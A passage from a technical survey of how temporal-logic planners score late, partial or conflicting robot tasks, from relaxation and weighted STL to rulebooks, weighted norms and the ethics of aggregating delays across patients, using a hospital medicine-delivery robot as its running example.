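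The solver times are stronger evidence for relaxation because they do not depend on which score one prefers. Minimising relaxation was about 16 times faster than maximising θ⁻ and about 29 times faster than maximising θ⁺. However, these times come from one robot with one set of tasks, and in the earlier planning tests solver times varied a great deal between similar problems.

### Dropping a task

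In a second test, the best plan dropped one task and did the other two on time. The score was (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.33, and the solver took 2.3 seconds.

With three tasks, dropping one carries the same penalty as relaxations totaling 1. In the first test the relaxations totaled 0.831, so keeping all three tasks gave a smaller penalty than dropping one, even if dropping it would have let the other two finish on time.

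The same arithmetic could apply to three patients who each have an eleven-reading window. Suppose the robot can either deliver to all three a few minutes late or skip one and reach the other two on time. If each delivery would be three minutes late, the scores add up to 9/11, and the robot visits everyone. With one more minute of delay per patient, the total rises to 12/11, and the robot skips a patient. The score does not determine whether a hospital may leave out a patient to keep the others on schedule.

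Part of the problem is that every removed task carries the same penalty. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025) lets the user set a penalty for each change. In its example, a robot has to fetch bread and ice cream from a supermarket. The penalty is 5 for buying the bread at a local bakery, 7 for buying the ice cream at the nearest shop, and 12 for leaving out the ice cream. Leaving out the bread isn't on the list, so the planner cannot do it.

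A hospital could use such a list to set a much higher penalty for skipping a heart drug than for skipping a vitamin tablet. The list could also include substitutes, such as leaving the medicine at the nurses' desk. But these penalties depend on which tasks the robot does, not how late it does them, so they would have to be combined with a score for time.

Buyukkocak and Aksaray have since applied minimal relaxation to robots that plan as they go, in *Resilient Online Planning for Mobile Robots With Minimal Relaxation* (2025).

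### Deadlines that a whole system can keep

The relaxation of one record shows how late the robot was that time. Before making a promise to patients, a hospital needs to know which deadline the robot will always meet. Vasile and colleagues can check whether every behaviour in a model meets some finite deadline, but their check does not show what that deadline is.

*Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (Andrew, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) finds the tightest deadline that always holds. It uses metric temporal logic, which has timed operators like those of STL but works with true-or-false conditions instead of numerical signals. The opening example is a lift that should arrive within 30 seconds of a call. If its main motor fails and a weaker one takes over, the tightest deadline that always holds may be 60 seconds.

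Their algorithm repeats two steps:

1. A model checker, which is a program that searches the possible behaviours of a system, looks for one that violates the requirement.
2. The algorithm finds the smallest change to the window that would make this behaviour acceptable, and the search starts again with the new window.

It stops when the model checker finds no more violations, or finds a behaviour that no change to the window could make acceptable. If the medicine robot's longest possible trip ended at minute 50, the result would be F[20,50] bedside. If the robot could get stuck on even one possible trip, there would be no result. So this method does distinguish "late" from "never", and it treats "never" as a fault in the system instead of a very long delay.

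Andrew and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot that searches for food and should return to rest within 3 time units. In its first round, the algorithm found that no deadline would work, because the robot could alternate forever between scanning the area and moving towards food. They then added a battery to the model, so the robot had to go home when its charge ran low. With this change, the algorithm reached a deadline of 20 time units in four rounds.

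They also looked at 419 requirements from eight engineering projects, including a lung ventilator, a drone and an aircraft. About 30% contained a window that the algorithm could relax (the paper gives the number as both 124 and 127). Relaxing means allowing more time in 116 of these, and requiring something for a shorter time in 11. For example, regulations require the ventilator to keep running for 120 minutes after a power failure, but a degraded one might manage only 90. Knowing the shortfall helps an engineer understand the fault, but it does not make 90 minutes acceptable.

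The algorithm moves only the end of one window at a time, and the user has to choose which window. This is enough for late deliveries, but not for a robot that brings a heart monitor at minute 40 when the requirement is G[30,60] bedside. The window still includes minute 30, when the robot is away, however early it ends. The algorithm would find no acceptable window, although the robot is at the bedside for the last 20 minutes.

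### When more time does not help

Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, object that adjusting times alone does not capture partial violations in space. In one of their examples, a self-driving car on a narrow road must make way for an ambulance, stay on its side of a double yellow line and keep its distance from other vehicles. There may be no manoeuvre that does all three. Waiting would block the ambulance, but crossing the line slightly could let it through.

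Their planner first divides the rules into negotiable and non-negotiable ones. It leaves the non-negotiable rules unchanged, allows the space robustness of each negotiable rule to fall below zero by an amount δ, and looks for the plan with the smallest total δ. Several plans often have the same total, so a second stage compares their consequences, such as the probability and severity of a collision with each nearby road user.

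In the medicine example, this method works well where temporal relaxation works badly, and vice versa. A robot that stops for good three metres from the bed needs a δ of only 2 metres, but temporal relaxation scores it the same as a robot that never came. A robot that arrives one minute late needs a deadline extension of only one minute, but a δ of 19 metres. A hospital could use temporal relaxation for the delivery and this method for the stopping place.

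The hospital would also need to stop the planner from trading away some rules, such as staying half a metre away from people. Setting a tolerance of zero in the 2022 score would not do this, because the planner could still remove the rule for a penalty of only 0.33 when the formula has three requirements. The hospital would have to impose the rule as a separate constraint, as Wu and Lyu do.

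## Weighted signal temporal logic: preferences about when

The formula F[20,30] bedside accepts a visit at any minute from 20 to 30, but a patient in pain would rather have the medicine at minute 20. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) extends STL to express such preferences. In weighted signal temporal logic (wSTL), the operators "and", "or", F and G carry positive weights. "And" and "or" have one weight for each subtask, while F and G have one for each moment in the window.

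Mehdipour and colleagues call the weight *importance* for "and" and G, where everything must hold, and *priority* for "or" and F, where one success is enough. If a robot must deliver medicine and keep its distance from people, keeping its distance may have the higher importance. If it can leave the medicine at the bedside or at the nurses' desk, the bedside may have the higher priority.

Weights change a formula's score but not what counts as satisfying it. A visit at minute 31 violates F[20,30] bedside whatever the weights are. The score must also remain sound, as space robustness is. Many scores meet this condition, and Mehdipour and colleagues describe two in detail.

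### The min-based score

The min-based score is a weighted form of space robustness. It divides each weight by the sum of the weights, so that the normalised weights w̄ add up to 1. It then multiplies the score of each part by a factor before taking the usual minimum or maximum.

| Operator | Factor if the part's score is positive | Factor if it is negative |
|---|---|---|
| "and", G | 1 − w̄ | w̄ |
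| "or", F | w̄ | 1 − w̄ |

These factors make a part with a larger weight more likely to determine the result. In one example, a signal must stay above one limit, with weight 4, and below another, with weight 2, so the normalised weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If the signal meets both limits with 0.25 to spare, the first limit gives 1/3 × 0.25 = 0.083 and the second gives 2/3 × 0.25 = 0.167. The score is the smaller value, 0.083, so the limit with weight 4 sets it. If the signal breaks both limits by 0.25, the first gives 2/3 × −0.25 = −0.167 and the second gives 1/3 × −0.25 = −0.083, so the limit with weight 4 again sets the score, at −0.167.

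Mehdipour and colleagues also used weights to plan a robot's path. The robot had to visit region A or region B, then region C, and A and B were equally easy to reach. It went through A when the weights were 2 for A and 1 for B, and through B when the weights were swapped. Wang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Logic Guided Motion Primitives for Complex Manipulation Tasks with User Preferences*, applied the same formula to a robot arm that carries a chemical either through an area where people work or around it. Their logic has no time windows, and they weight only subtasks.

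Equal weights do not reproduce ordinary space robustness, because they halve the score of a two-part formula and, in the medicine example, divide a punctual visit's score by eleven. In continuous time, though not with separate readings, the formula can also turn a negative score positive. There, w̄ is a weight divided by an integral, so it depends on the unit of time. With equal weights, w̄ for a ten-minute window is 0.1 if time is in minutes but 6 if it is in hours. In hours, the factor for a missed delivery would be 1 − 6 = −5, which makes its negative score positive.

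### The mean-based score

The min-based score depends on a single part or moment. The other score uses weighted averages to take account of more of them. For "and" and G, it has two rules:

- If every part is positive, the score is the weighted geometric mean, x₁ to the power w̄₁ times x₂ to the power w̄₂, and so on.
- Otherwise, the score is the sum of w̄ × x over the negative parts, and positive parts count as zero.

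"Or" and F work the opposite way. If every part is negative, the score is minus the weighted geometric mean of their absolute values. Otherwise, it is the sum of w̄ × x over the positive parts.

Mehdipour and colleagues use this score for a car that must reach its destination, avoid a blocked stretch of road and stay in its lane, but cannot do all three. One path crosses the blocked stretch and the other leaves the lane. Each path breaks its rule for two of the eight readings, so the broken rule scores −2/8. With equal weights on the three rules, both paths score −0.083. If avoiding the blockage has weight 2 and the other rules each have weight 1, crossing the blocked stretch scores −0.125 and leaving the lane scores −0.0625, so the car leaves its lane.

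For a G formula, the mean-based score also measures total time in violation, and weights can make some of that time count more. In the heart monitor example, robot A was absent for 16 of the 31 readings and robot B for the first 10. If "bedside" scores +1 when true and −1 when false, robot A scores −0.52 and robot B scores −0.32. Suppose the readings for minutes 30 to 39 matter three times as much as the rest. Robot A missed six of those and robot B missed all ten, so their scores become −0.55 and −0.59, which reverses the ranking.

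### Multiplying by the weight

In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) use a simpler score, which multiplies each part by its weight, without normalising, and takes the minimum or maximum as usual. Weights of 1 give ordinary space robustness. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) use the same rule.

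This change can reverse the effect of a weight. Suppose a robot must keep its distance from people (weight 4) and stop close enough to the bed (weight 2). Two plans meet both requirements.

| Plan | Margin around people | Margin at the bed | 2020 min-based score | Simple multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 m | 0.3 m | 0.067 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.3 m | 0.2 m | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The 2020 formula ranks plan Y higher, and plan Y leaves more room around people. Simple multiplication ranks plan X higher, even though the weight on keeping away from people is twice as large. Multiplying by 4 inflates the margin around people, so the minimum comes from the bed margin instead.

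When the plans break both requirements, the two methods agree and give the higher score to the plan with the smaller breach of the rule about people. If the margins in the table were all negative, plan X would score −0.133 and plan Y −0.2 under the 2020 formula, compared with −0.8 and −1.2 under simple multiplication.

Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues acknowledge in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that the size of a weight is hard to interpret for this reason. This matters little when a program fits the weights to people's choices, because the program can give a small weight to whatever should decide the score. But a nurse who set the weights by hand could easily get the opposite of what she wanted.

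### Rewarding early arrival

Mehdipour and colleagues favour early success by giving each time step γ times the weight of the step before, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Their example is an F formula over steps 0 to 3. With γ = 0.5, the weights are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which normalise to 0.533, 0.267, 0.133 and 0.067.

They compare three signals, called S₄, S₅ and S₆. The published scores fit the positive readings below.

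| Signal | Positive readings | No weights | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₄ | 0.5 at step 2, 1 at step 3 | 0.375 | 0.330 | 0.133 | 0.005 |
| S₅ | 1 at step 0, 0.5 at step 1 | 0.375 | 0.420 | 0.666 | 0.945 |
| S₆ | 1 at step 1, 0.5 at step 3 | 0.375 | 0.367 | 0.300 | 0.090 |

The scores are mean-based, so S₅ at γ = 0.5 gets 0.533 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.5, or about 0.67. The three signals tie without weights and under space robustness, which is 1 for each. With weights, the earliest signal scores highest, and its lead over the other two grows as γ falls. *A Signal Temporal Logic Approach for Task-Based Coordination of Multi-Aerial Systems* (2024), which plans drone inspections of wind turbines, adopts wSTL partly because finishing ahead of a deadline may be preferable.

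The mean-based score also rewards staying longer, which may not suit a delivery. With γ = 0.9 in the medicine example, a robot scores 0.40 if it waits at the bedside from minute 25 to minute 30, but 0.15 if it drops off the medicine at minute 20 and leaves. The min-based score avoids this because it counts only the best moment.

### Weights stop at the edge of the window

Weights inside F[20,30] cannot measure how late a delivery is. The table shows all three scores for the medicine example, with γ = 0.9 and a starting weight of 1 at minute 20. "Bedside" again scores +1 or −1.

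| Case | 2020 min-based score | 2020 mean-based score | Simple multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit at minute 25 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.59 |
| Visit at minute 30 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.35 |
| Visit at minute 31 | −0.85 | −1 | −0.35 |
| Visit at minute 50 | −0.85 | −1 | −0.35 |
| No visit | −0.85 | −1 | −0.35 |

The two punctual visits get different scores, as intended, but the last three cases tie in every column. The formula uses only the eleven readings from minute 20 to minute 30, and in all three cases each of those readings is −1. Simple multiplication multiplies each reading by its weight and takes the largest result, which here is minus the smallest weight, or −0.35. Other weights would change this score, but it would still be the same for all three cases.

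Using the robot's distance from the bed instead of +1 and −1 would distinguish only the visit at minute 31 from the other two, as ordinary space robustness does.

One solution is to widen the window to F[20,60] and give the later minutes smaller weights. Suppose the weight is 1 up to minute 30 and then halves every ten minutes. Under simple multiplication, the visits at minutes 25 and 30 score 1, the visit at minute 31 scores 0.93, the visit at minute 50 scores 0.25, and never visiting scores −0.13. This ranking is sensible, but the visit at minute 50 now has a positive score because it satisfies the new formula, which moves the deadline to minute 60.

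This matters for a planner that must satisfy the formula but can trade its score against other goals. Mehdipour and colleagues' planner subtracts a penalty for effort from the score and accepts any plan whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. With the wider window, it could schedule arrival for minute 50 to save energy, even if arrival by minute 30 was possible. Similarly, in the clock-fault tests, Malik's controller could miss weighted goals for a penalty, and it arrived late even with a working clock.

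### Rewriting the formula to rank late arrivals

The way a formula is written partly determines which rankings of a set of signals its weights can produce. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) study these rankings under simple multiplication in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*. However the formula is written, positive weights never change the sign of a score, so every signal with a positive score ranks above every signal with a negative one, and signals that score zero always tie.

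Other limits disappear when the formula is rewritten in a logically equivalent form. One example uses the formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" to rank four signals, each with a different balance between x and y. Weights can produce only six of the 24 possible rankings (the paper lists seven). Joining two copies of the formula with "or", each with its own weights, makes all 24 possible, but joining them with "and" does not help.

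Rewriting also solves the problem with the medicine deadline. We can write the deadline as "F[20,30] bedside and F[20,40] bedside and F[20,50] bedside and F[20,60] bedside". A visit that satisfies the first requirement satisfies the others too, so the deadline is still minute 30. We can then give the four requirements weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and use simple multiplication.

| Case | Requirements missed | Weighted F[20,60] | Four requirements |
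|---|---|---|---|
| Visit at minute 25 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Visit at minute 30 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Visit at minute 31 | F[20,30] | 0.93 | −1 |
| Visit at minute 50 | F[20,30], F[20,40] | 0.25 | −2 |
| No visit | all four | −0.13 | −4 |

The late visits now have negative scores, the later one ranks lower, and never visiting gets the lowest score, which is finite. The grading is coarse, since visits at minutes 31 and 40 tie. Giving each minute up to 60 its own score would take 31 requirements. Someone also has to decide how quickly the weights should rise.

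Even a flexible formula may not be able to produce every ranking of a given set of signals. Karagulle and colleagues tested a formula for a robot that had to visit one of two regions and then a third. They showed that changing its weights can put at least one set of 45 signals in any order. Their test could not confirm this for 12 very similar paths they had generated, but that result is inconclusive because the test can miss cases where every ranking is possible.

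### Learning weights from choices

Few people could say what weight they attach to minute 27, but most can say which of two deliveries they prefer. A program can work out weights from such choices:

1. An engineer writes the rules as a formula and leaves the weights unknown.
2. A person sees pairs of behaviours and picks one from each pair.
3. The program looks for weights that give the preferred behaviour the higher score in as many pairs as possible.

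Multiplying all the outermost weights by the same positive number does not change any ranking. The 2023 paper proves that the program can therefore limit its search to weights no greater than 1. The simplest search tries many random sets of weights and keeps the best one. The program can also use a gradient method if smooth approximations replace the minimum, the maximum and the count of matched pairs.

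### The driving studies

The 2023 study tested this method on two simulated driving scenes, one with a car approaching a stop sign and one with a pedestrian crossing the road. For each scene, eight people aged 25 to 35 chose between the two behaviours in each of 50 pairs, drawn from 100 simulated drives that all obeyed the rules.

For each person, the program learned from 35 pairs and predicted the other 15, repeating this with ten random splits. The random search tried 1,000 sets of weights per split. Karagulle and colleagues compared the program with a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes, and the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing an option grows with its advantage in score. Neither of these standard methods uses the traffic rules as constraints.

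| Method | Correct predictions, stop sign | Correct predictions, pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| wSTL, random search | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| wSTL, gradient method | 72.4% | too slow to finish |
| Bradley–Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

The differences between the methods are small for a study with eight people per scene. In the stop sign scene, participants answered the same questions twice, and all the methods made worse predictions for people whose answers were less consistent.

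The methods differed much more in a safety test that used one participant's data and 100 pairs of drives, each with one lawful and one unlawful drive. After training only on lawful drives, wSTL ranked the lawful drive higher in every pair, the Bradley–Terry model in 40% of pairs, and the support vector machine in 31%. Adding 50 mixed pairs to the training data raised the latter two to 87% and 100%, respectively. wSTL's perfect result follows mathematically, because no positive weights can rank a violation above a success. This guarantees safety only as far as the formula describes the rules correctly.

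Participants found it hard to answer fifty questions, so the 2024 study asked at most 12 per scene. After each answer, the program chose the next question likely to reveal the most about the weights. Eleven people sat in a driving simulator and compared recordings made by professional racing drivers, who had again obeyed the rules. The learned weights matched 94% of the answers used for learning. Each person then answered three more questions per scene, and the weights matched 79% of those answers.

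Since every drive that people compared was lawful, neither study shows whether learned weights match people's judgements of violations, such as how bad it is to be late. With F[20,30] bedside alone, a program could not learn that a nurse prefers a visit at minute 31 to one at minute 50, because the two always tie. With the four requirements above, it could learn this by giving F[20,40] a larger weight than F[20,30]. It still could not learn that, because the patient will be asleep until minute 40, she prefers a visit then to one at minute 25. The weights also would not determine how serious a delay is, which may differ from what people prefer.

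### Robot paths and Formula 1

Random search can miss the best weights. The 2025 paper turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, which can in principle find them. Taking logarithms keeps the program linear by turning products of unknown weights into sums.

Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so Karagulle and colleagues first remove every part of the formula whose sign differs from that of the whole, since such a part cannot affect the result. For example, if a robot visits the bedside at minute 25, the negative readings at the other minutes never determine the maximum. For a behaviour with a negative score, the program uses the absolute values of the remaining numbers and restores the sign afterwards.

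The first test of the method used ten simulated robot paths, generated from random weights, and no human participants. The paths were grouped into five pairs, and each pair was assigned a preference. A second version of the data reversed one preference, and a third reversed all five. The program learned different weights each time, and planning with those weights produced visibly different paths. This shows that the method responds to small changes in the data, but not that it captures anyone's real preferences.

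The second test used the finishing order of cars in Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula described a good race in terms of laps completed, starting position, distance from the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. The program learned from the races of 2021, 2022 and 2024, then predicted the 2025 order. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs of cars placed in the right order, so guessing would score about 50%.

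| Formula and cars included | Random search, training | Random search, 2025 | New method, training | New method, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula, finishers only | 86.7% | 82.5% | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| Full formula, all cars | 81.2% | 78.8% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| No lap times, finishers only | 86.7% | 82.5% | 93.9% | 81.7% |
| No lap times, all cars | 81.3% | 78.9% | 90.2% | 64.7% |

The new method always fitted the training races better, although the solver stopped after four hours and may not have found the best weights. It predicted the 2025 race better in only one of the four cases. Without lap times and with all cars included, it did much worse than random search, which Karagulle and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A ward that learned weights from a few dozen past deliveries would run the same risk, so it would need to test them on deliveries left out of the training data.

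Karagulle and colleagues also use the weights to rank the parts of a good race by importance. Among cars that finished, starting position ranked first and laps completed last. Among all cars, lap times ranked first and laps completed second. These rankings need careful interpretation because, when each requirement's score is simply multiplied by its weight, a requirement with a small weight is more likely to determine the overall score of a car that meets every requirement.

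## Combining lateness across several tasks and people

A hospital robot usually has several deliveries to make, and reaching one patient on time can make it late for another. To choose between whole plans, a planner needs a rule that ranks them by taking all their delays into account.

Suppose the robot has four duties, each for a different patient, and the lift breaks down. Plan X makes one delivery 20 minutes late and the other three on time. Plan Y makes all four 6 minutes late. The table compares the plans under four common rules. One of these, strict priority, ranks the duties in advance and compares plans on the highest-ranked duty, moving to the next duty only when the plans tie.

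| Rule | Plan X | Plan Y | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 20 | 6 | Y |
| Sum | 20 | 24 | X |
| Average | 5 | 6 | X |
| Strict priority, if X delays the top duty | 20 | 6 | Y |
| Strict priority, if X delays another duty | 0 | 6 | X |

The delays are the same in every row, so the rule alone determines whether one patient waits a long time or four wait a short time. Choosing the rule is therefore an ethical decision, even if an engineer picks it because it is easier to compute.

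### What each rule leaves out

The worst-case score doesn't depend on how many people are late. A plan that made all four deliveries 20 minutes late would score 20, the same as plan X. Space robustness and time robustness both work this way when "and" joins several requirements.

The worst-case rule can also spread a delay across tasks. In the test where Buyukkocak and Aksaray minimised average relaxation by dropping one of three tasks, a planner that maximised time robustness missed all three deadlines, because limiting the hardest task's delay made the other two late. Neither result is obviously right if each task is to deliver medicine to a different patient.

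The sum does not depend on how the delays are distributed, so one patient waiting 24 minutes counts the same as four waiting 6 minutes each. If early deliveries count as negative lateness, they can even cancel out a late one. For example, if plan X's other three deliveries were each 10 minutes early, its total would be −10.

Weighting each patient's delay does not always allow a planner to choose a plan that shares the delay evenly. Suppose there are two patients and three possible plans, with delays of 0 and 20 minutes, 20 and 0, or 11 and 11. Whatever the weights, one of the uneven plans has a lower weighted sum than the even one, so the planner never chooses the even plan. The worst-case rule would choose it. Halder and colleagues list this limitation among the drawbacks of weighted sums.

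If the number of duties is fixed, the average ranks plans in the same order as the sum. However, adding 16 punctual deliveries to plan X would cut its average from 5 minutes to 1 without helping the patient who waits 20 minutes. Averaging only the late deliveries would give 20 minutes for plan X and 6 for plan Y, which reverses the ranking. Halder and colleagues also show that an average can understate a severe breach. When one requirement scores −100 and another just passes with 0.1, an averaging version of robustness gives about −50.

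### Window lengths and nested averages

The STL relaxation score divides each delay by the length of its window before averaging. If all four windows have eleven readings, a 6-minute delay scores 6/11, or 0.55. A 20-minute delay exceeds the tolerance used earlier, so it scores 1. Plan X averages 0.25 and plan Y averages 0.55, so X is better by this measure.

Suppose the three patients who are on time under plan X have windows of 61 readings. A 6-minute delay for them scores 6/61, or about 0.10, which brings plan Y's average down to 0.21. Plan X still averages 0.25, so Y is now better, although nobody's delay has changed. Dividing by the window makes sense if a long window means the patient can easily wait, but less sense if the hospital chose a long window because the ward is hard to reach.

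Another effect comes from the definition of "and". Buyukkocak and Aksaray define the score of "A and B" as the average of the two scores. With four duties, one could average the first two, average the result with the third, and average that with the fourth. This gives the duties weights of 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Measured in minutes, plan Y always scores 6, but plan X's score depends on where the late delivery comes in the formula:

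- first or second: 2.5
- third: 5
- fourth: 10

Plan X therefore loses only if someone happened to write the late delivery last. Buyukkocak and Aksaray seem to have meant a single average over all the tasks, because they divide by the number of tasks both in one of their proofs and in their published score of 0.277. Averaging two of the same three relaxations, then averaging the result with the third, would give 0.253, 0.279 or 0.299, depending on which comes last. These differences are small, but a programmer who followed the definition literally could unintentionally give one patient half the total weight.

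### Minimum-violation planning

Minimum-violation planning means reaching a goal while breaking the rules as little as possible. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, apply it to a self-driving car that may have to leave its lane to pass an obstruction. Their planner calculates the shortest total time that would have to be erased from the car's record for the rest to obey the rule. The penalty is that time multiplied by the rule's priority, so eight seconds in the wrong lane is penalized twice as much as four.

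The planner adds up the costs of rules in the same class and compares the classes in strict order. If several plans tie, it takes the fastest. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) sets out the problem in the same two stages, with the level of violation first and the cost of the path second.

This cost depends directly on how long the robot breaks a rule, but the rules have no deadlines. A hospital could still use the method to measure lateness by writing a rule for each patient that their medicine must not be overdue. The robot would break the rule for every minute between the deadline and the delivery. With four such rules of equal priority in one class, plan X would cost 20 and plan Y 24.

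Kamale, Karyofylli and Vasile (2021), in *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications*, compare several related methods. In their version of minimum-violation planning, each erased symbol carries a fixed penalty, so duration counts only if every symbol covers the same length of time. Another method divides the requirements into a hard set, which the robot must satisfy, and a soft set, which it satisfies if it can. Duration does not matter in this method, because the soft set is either satisfied or not. For deadlines, they add up the extensions to all the windows, whereas Vasile and colleagues used the largest extension in their work on TWTL.

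Under strict priority, a tiny difference can decide between plans. Halder and colleagues compare two plans with costs of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where the first number is the cost on the higher-priority rule. Strict priority picks the first plan, because 0.001 on the higher rule outweighs 98 on the lower one. They therefore sort each cost into bands and treat costs in the same band as equal. Bands for lateness might be "up to 5 minutes", "5 to 15" and "over 15". The problem remains at the edges of the bands, where a delay of 5.1 minutes would still rank below one of 5 whatever happened to the other patients.

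Their own cost for a single rule includes duration, which the user weights against the size of the violation.

### Rulebooks for automated driving

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that scores an outcome at zero if the outcome complies, and higher the more it violates the rule. A rulebook is a set of these rules with a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked.

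Duration enters only if the person writing a rule puts it there. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues give three possible scores:

- 1 if the car ever reaches the limit, and 0 otherwise
- the length of time spent above the limit
- that length of time multiplied by the car's highest excess speed

The last one can be harsh. A car that spends ten seconds above the limit but reaches 65 km/h only for a moment scores the same as one that drives at 65 km/h for all ten seconds.

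One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better. When the rules form a single ranked list, this is strict priority. If the four deliveries are separate rules of equal rank, plans X and Y are incomparable, because X is worse for one patient and Y is worse for three.

Developers can resolve such cases by merging rules of equal rank into one. The merged score must rise whenever any of the original scores rises. A sum meets this condition, whether it is unweighted or has positive weights. The worst-case rule fails it because raising the smaller of two delays leaves the maximum unchanged, so a hospital that adopted rulebooks could not use that rule to merge its deliveries.

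Censi and colleagues say that the priorities should ideally come from national regulations based on public discussion. One of their examples shows why engineers might not want to set them alone. A car must hit either an object in its lane or an oncoming vehicle in the other. Their rulebook puts avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the object.

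### Weighted norms for robots

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, assign a penalty to each violation instead of ranking the norms. Each norm is a temporal logic formula with a weight. At every time step, the robot either keeps a norm or suspends it, and each suspension adds the norm's weight to the total penalty, so the total grows with every step the norm is suspended. Penalties are also discounted by 1% for each step into the future.

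They tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

In one scenario, a puddle would damage the robot but would evaporate in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 and the penalty for damage is 200, so the robot waits. In another, broken glass is on the floor and the robot cannot warn the person nearby, who has a one-in-eight chance of walking into the room at each step. The penalty for leaving the glass for even one step is at least 5,001, so the robot cleans it up despite the damage to itself.

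In a third scenario, the robot can warn the person, but doing so may interrupt a phone call. It gives the warning and then leaves the glass there forever. The expected penalty for the interruption is about 4, and the penalty for never cleaning the room is 100 (1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 + … = 100). The total of about 104 is less than the penalty of 200 for damage.

The discount gives "never" a finite penalty, but it also makes later delays count for less. If each step is a minute, a delay that begins an hour from now adds only 55% as much penalty as the same delay beginning now, so a planner would tend to keep the patient with the later deadline waiting. The discount also limits the penalty for breaking any one norm to 100 times its weight. Breaking one norm of weight 1 forever carries a smaller penalty than a single step of damage now, but breaking three such norms forever carries a larger one, 300.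 Small burdens can therefore outweigh a large one if they fall under enough separate norms.

Kasenberg and Scheutz call the discounting of future wrongs debatable. They mention the average cost per step over an unlimited future as one alternative, but a temporary violation would add nothing to that average.

### The case for adding burdens

Philosophers disagree about whether many small burdens on different people can outweigh one large burden on a single person. Their examples usually involve headaches and deaths, but their main positions correspond to the rules above.

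*Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) defends adding harms across people with a chain of comparisons. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, and enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle. The chain continues through more severe injuries until enough mutilations are worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C, some number of mild headaches is worse than one death.

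To avoid this conclusion, one must reject either transitivity or one of the comparisons in the chain. Norcross thinks the comparison involving death is the most plausible one to reject, but then one death would have to be worse than the severe mutilation of everyone else in the universe. He also points out that most people do not think the United States must impose a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour, even though it would save lives and its main downside would be inconvenience to many drivers.

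This is also a problem for strict priority, which treats any breach of a higher rule as worse than any amount of delay. A hospital may want to rank avoiding collisions above punctuality. But if even the smallest reduction in collision risk took priority over every delivery, the robot could never make one, because every trip carries some risk.

*Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012), a blog post, quotes in full Derek Parfit's argument for adding up benefits across people. Suppose that in a community of just over a million people, we can give either one person an extra year of life (about half a million minutes) or everyone else an extra minute. If we choose the year every time, and each person receives it once, everyone gains about half a million minutes but gives up a million.

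The same thing can happen with plans X and Y. Suppose the lift breaks down on four days, and a different one of the four patients faces the 20-minute delay each day. If the robot follows plan X every day, each patient waits 20 minutes in total. The worst-case rule, which seems to protect the worst-off patient, chooses plan Y every day, and each patient waits 24 minutes in total.

A commenter on the post objects that an act can be wrong to repeat many times without being wrong to do once, as with taking fifty doses of a painkiller in a row, which would be harmful although one dose is not. The post's author replies that the doses interact, whereas each choice in Parfit's case has the same effect however often people make it. That answer seems good for minutes of life but less so for waiting, because one 20-minute wait for medicine may do more harm than four separate 6-minute waits.

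The argument also relies on people taking turns waiting. If the same patient is on the farthest ward every time, then under plan X that patient waits 80 minutes over the four days while the others don't wait at all, and gets nothing in return for the time the others save.

### The case against adding burdens

Opponents of adding start from this lack of compensation. Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, argues that many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine, because "suffering is not additive in this way." Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, connects the objection to John Rawls's complaint that offsetting one person's loss with other people's gains ignores that they are separate people. In T. M. Scanlon's version, we must be able to justify an action to each person it affects, using only reasons that concern individuals.

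In the hospital, one patient can object to a 20-minute delay under plan X, while nobody can object to a delay of more than 6 minutes under plan Y. Counting only the strongest individual objection gives the worst-case rule.

However, numbers sometimes do seem to matter. If we can save either one stranger or two others from death, the strongest objection is the same on both sides. Taurek accepts this and would toss a coin. Scanlon argues that the additional person must make a difference and so breaks the tie. A planner could do something similar by comparing the longest delays first, then the next longest, and so on. One patient waiting 20 minutes would then be better than four waiting 20 minutes, and plan Y would still beat plan X.

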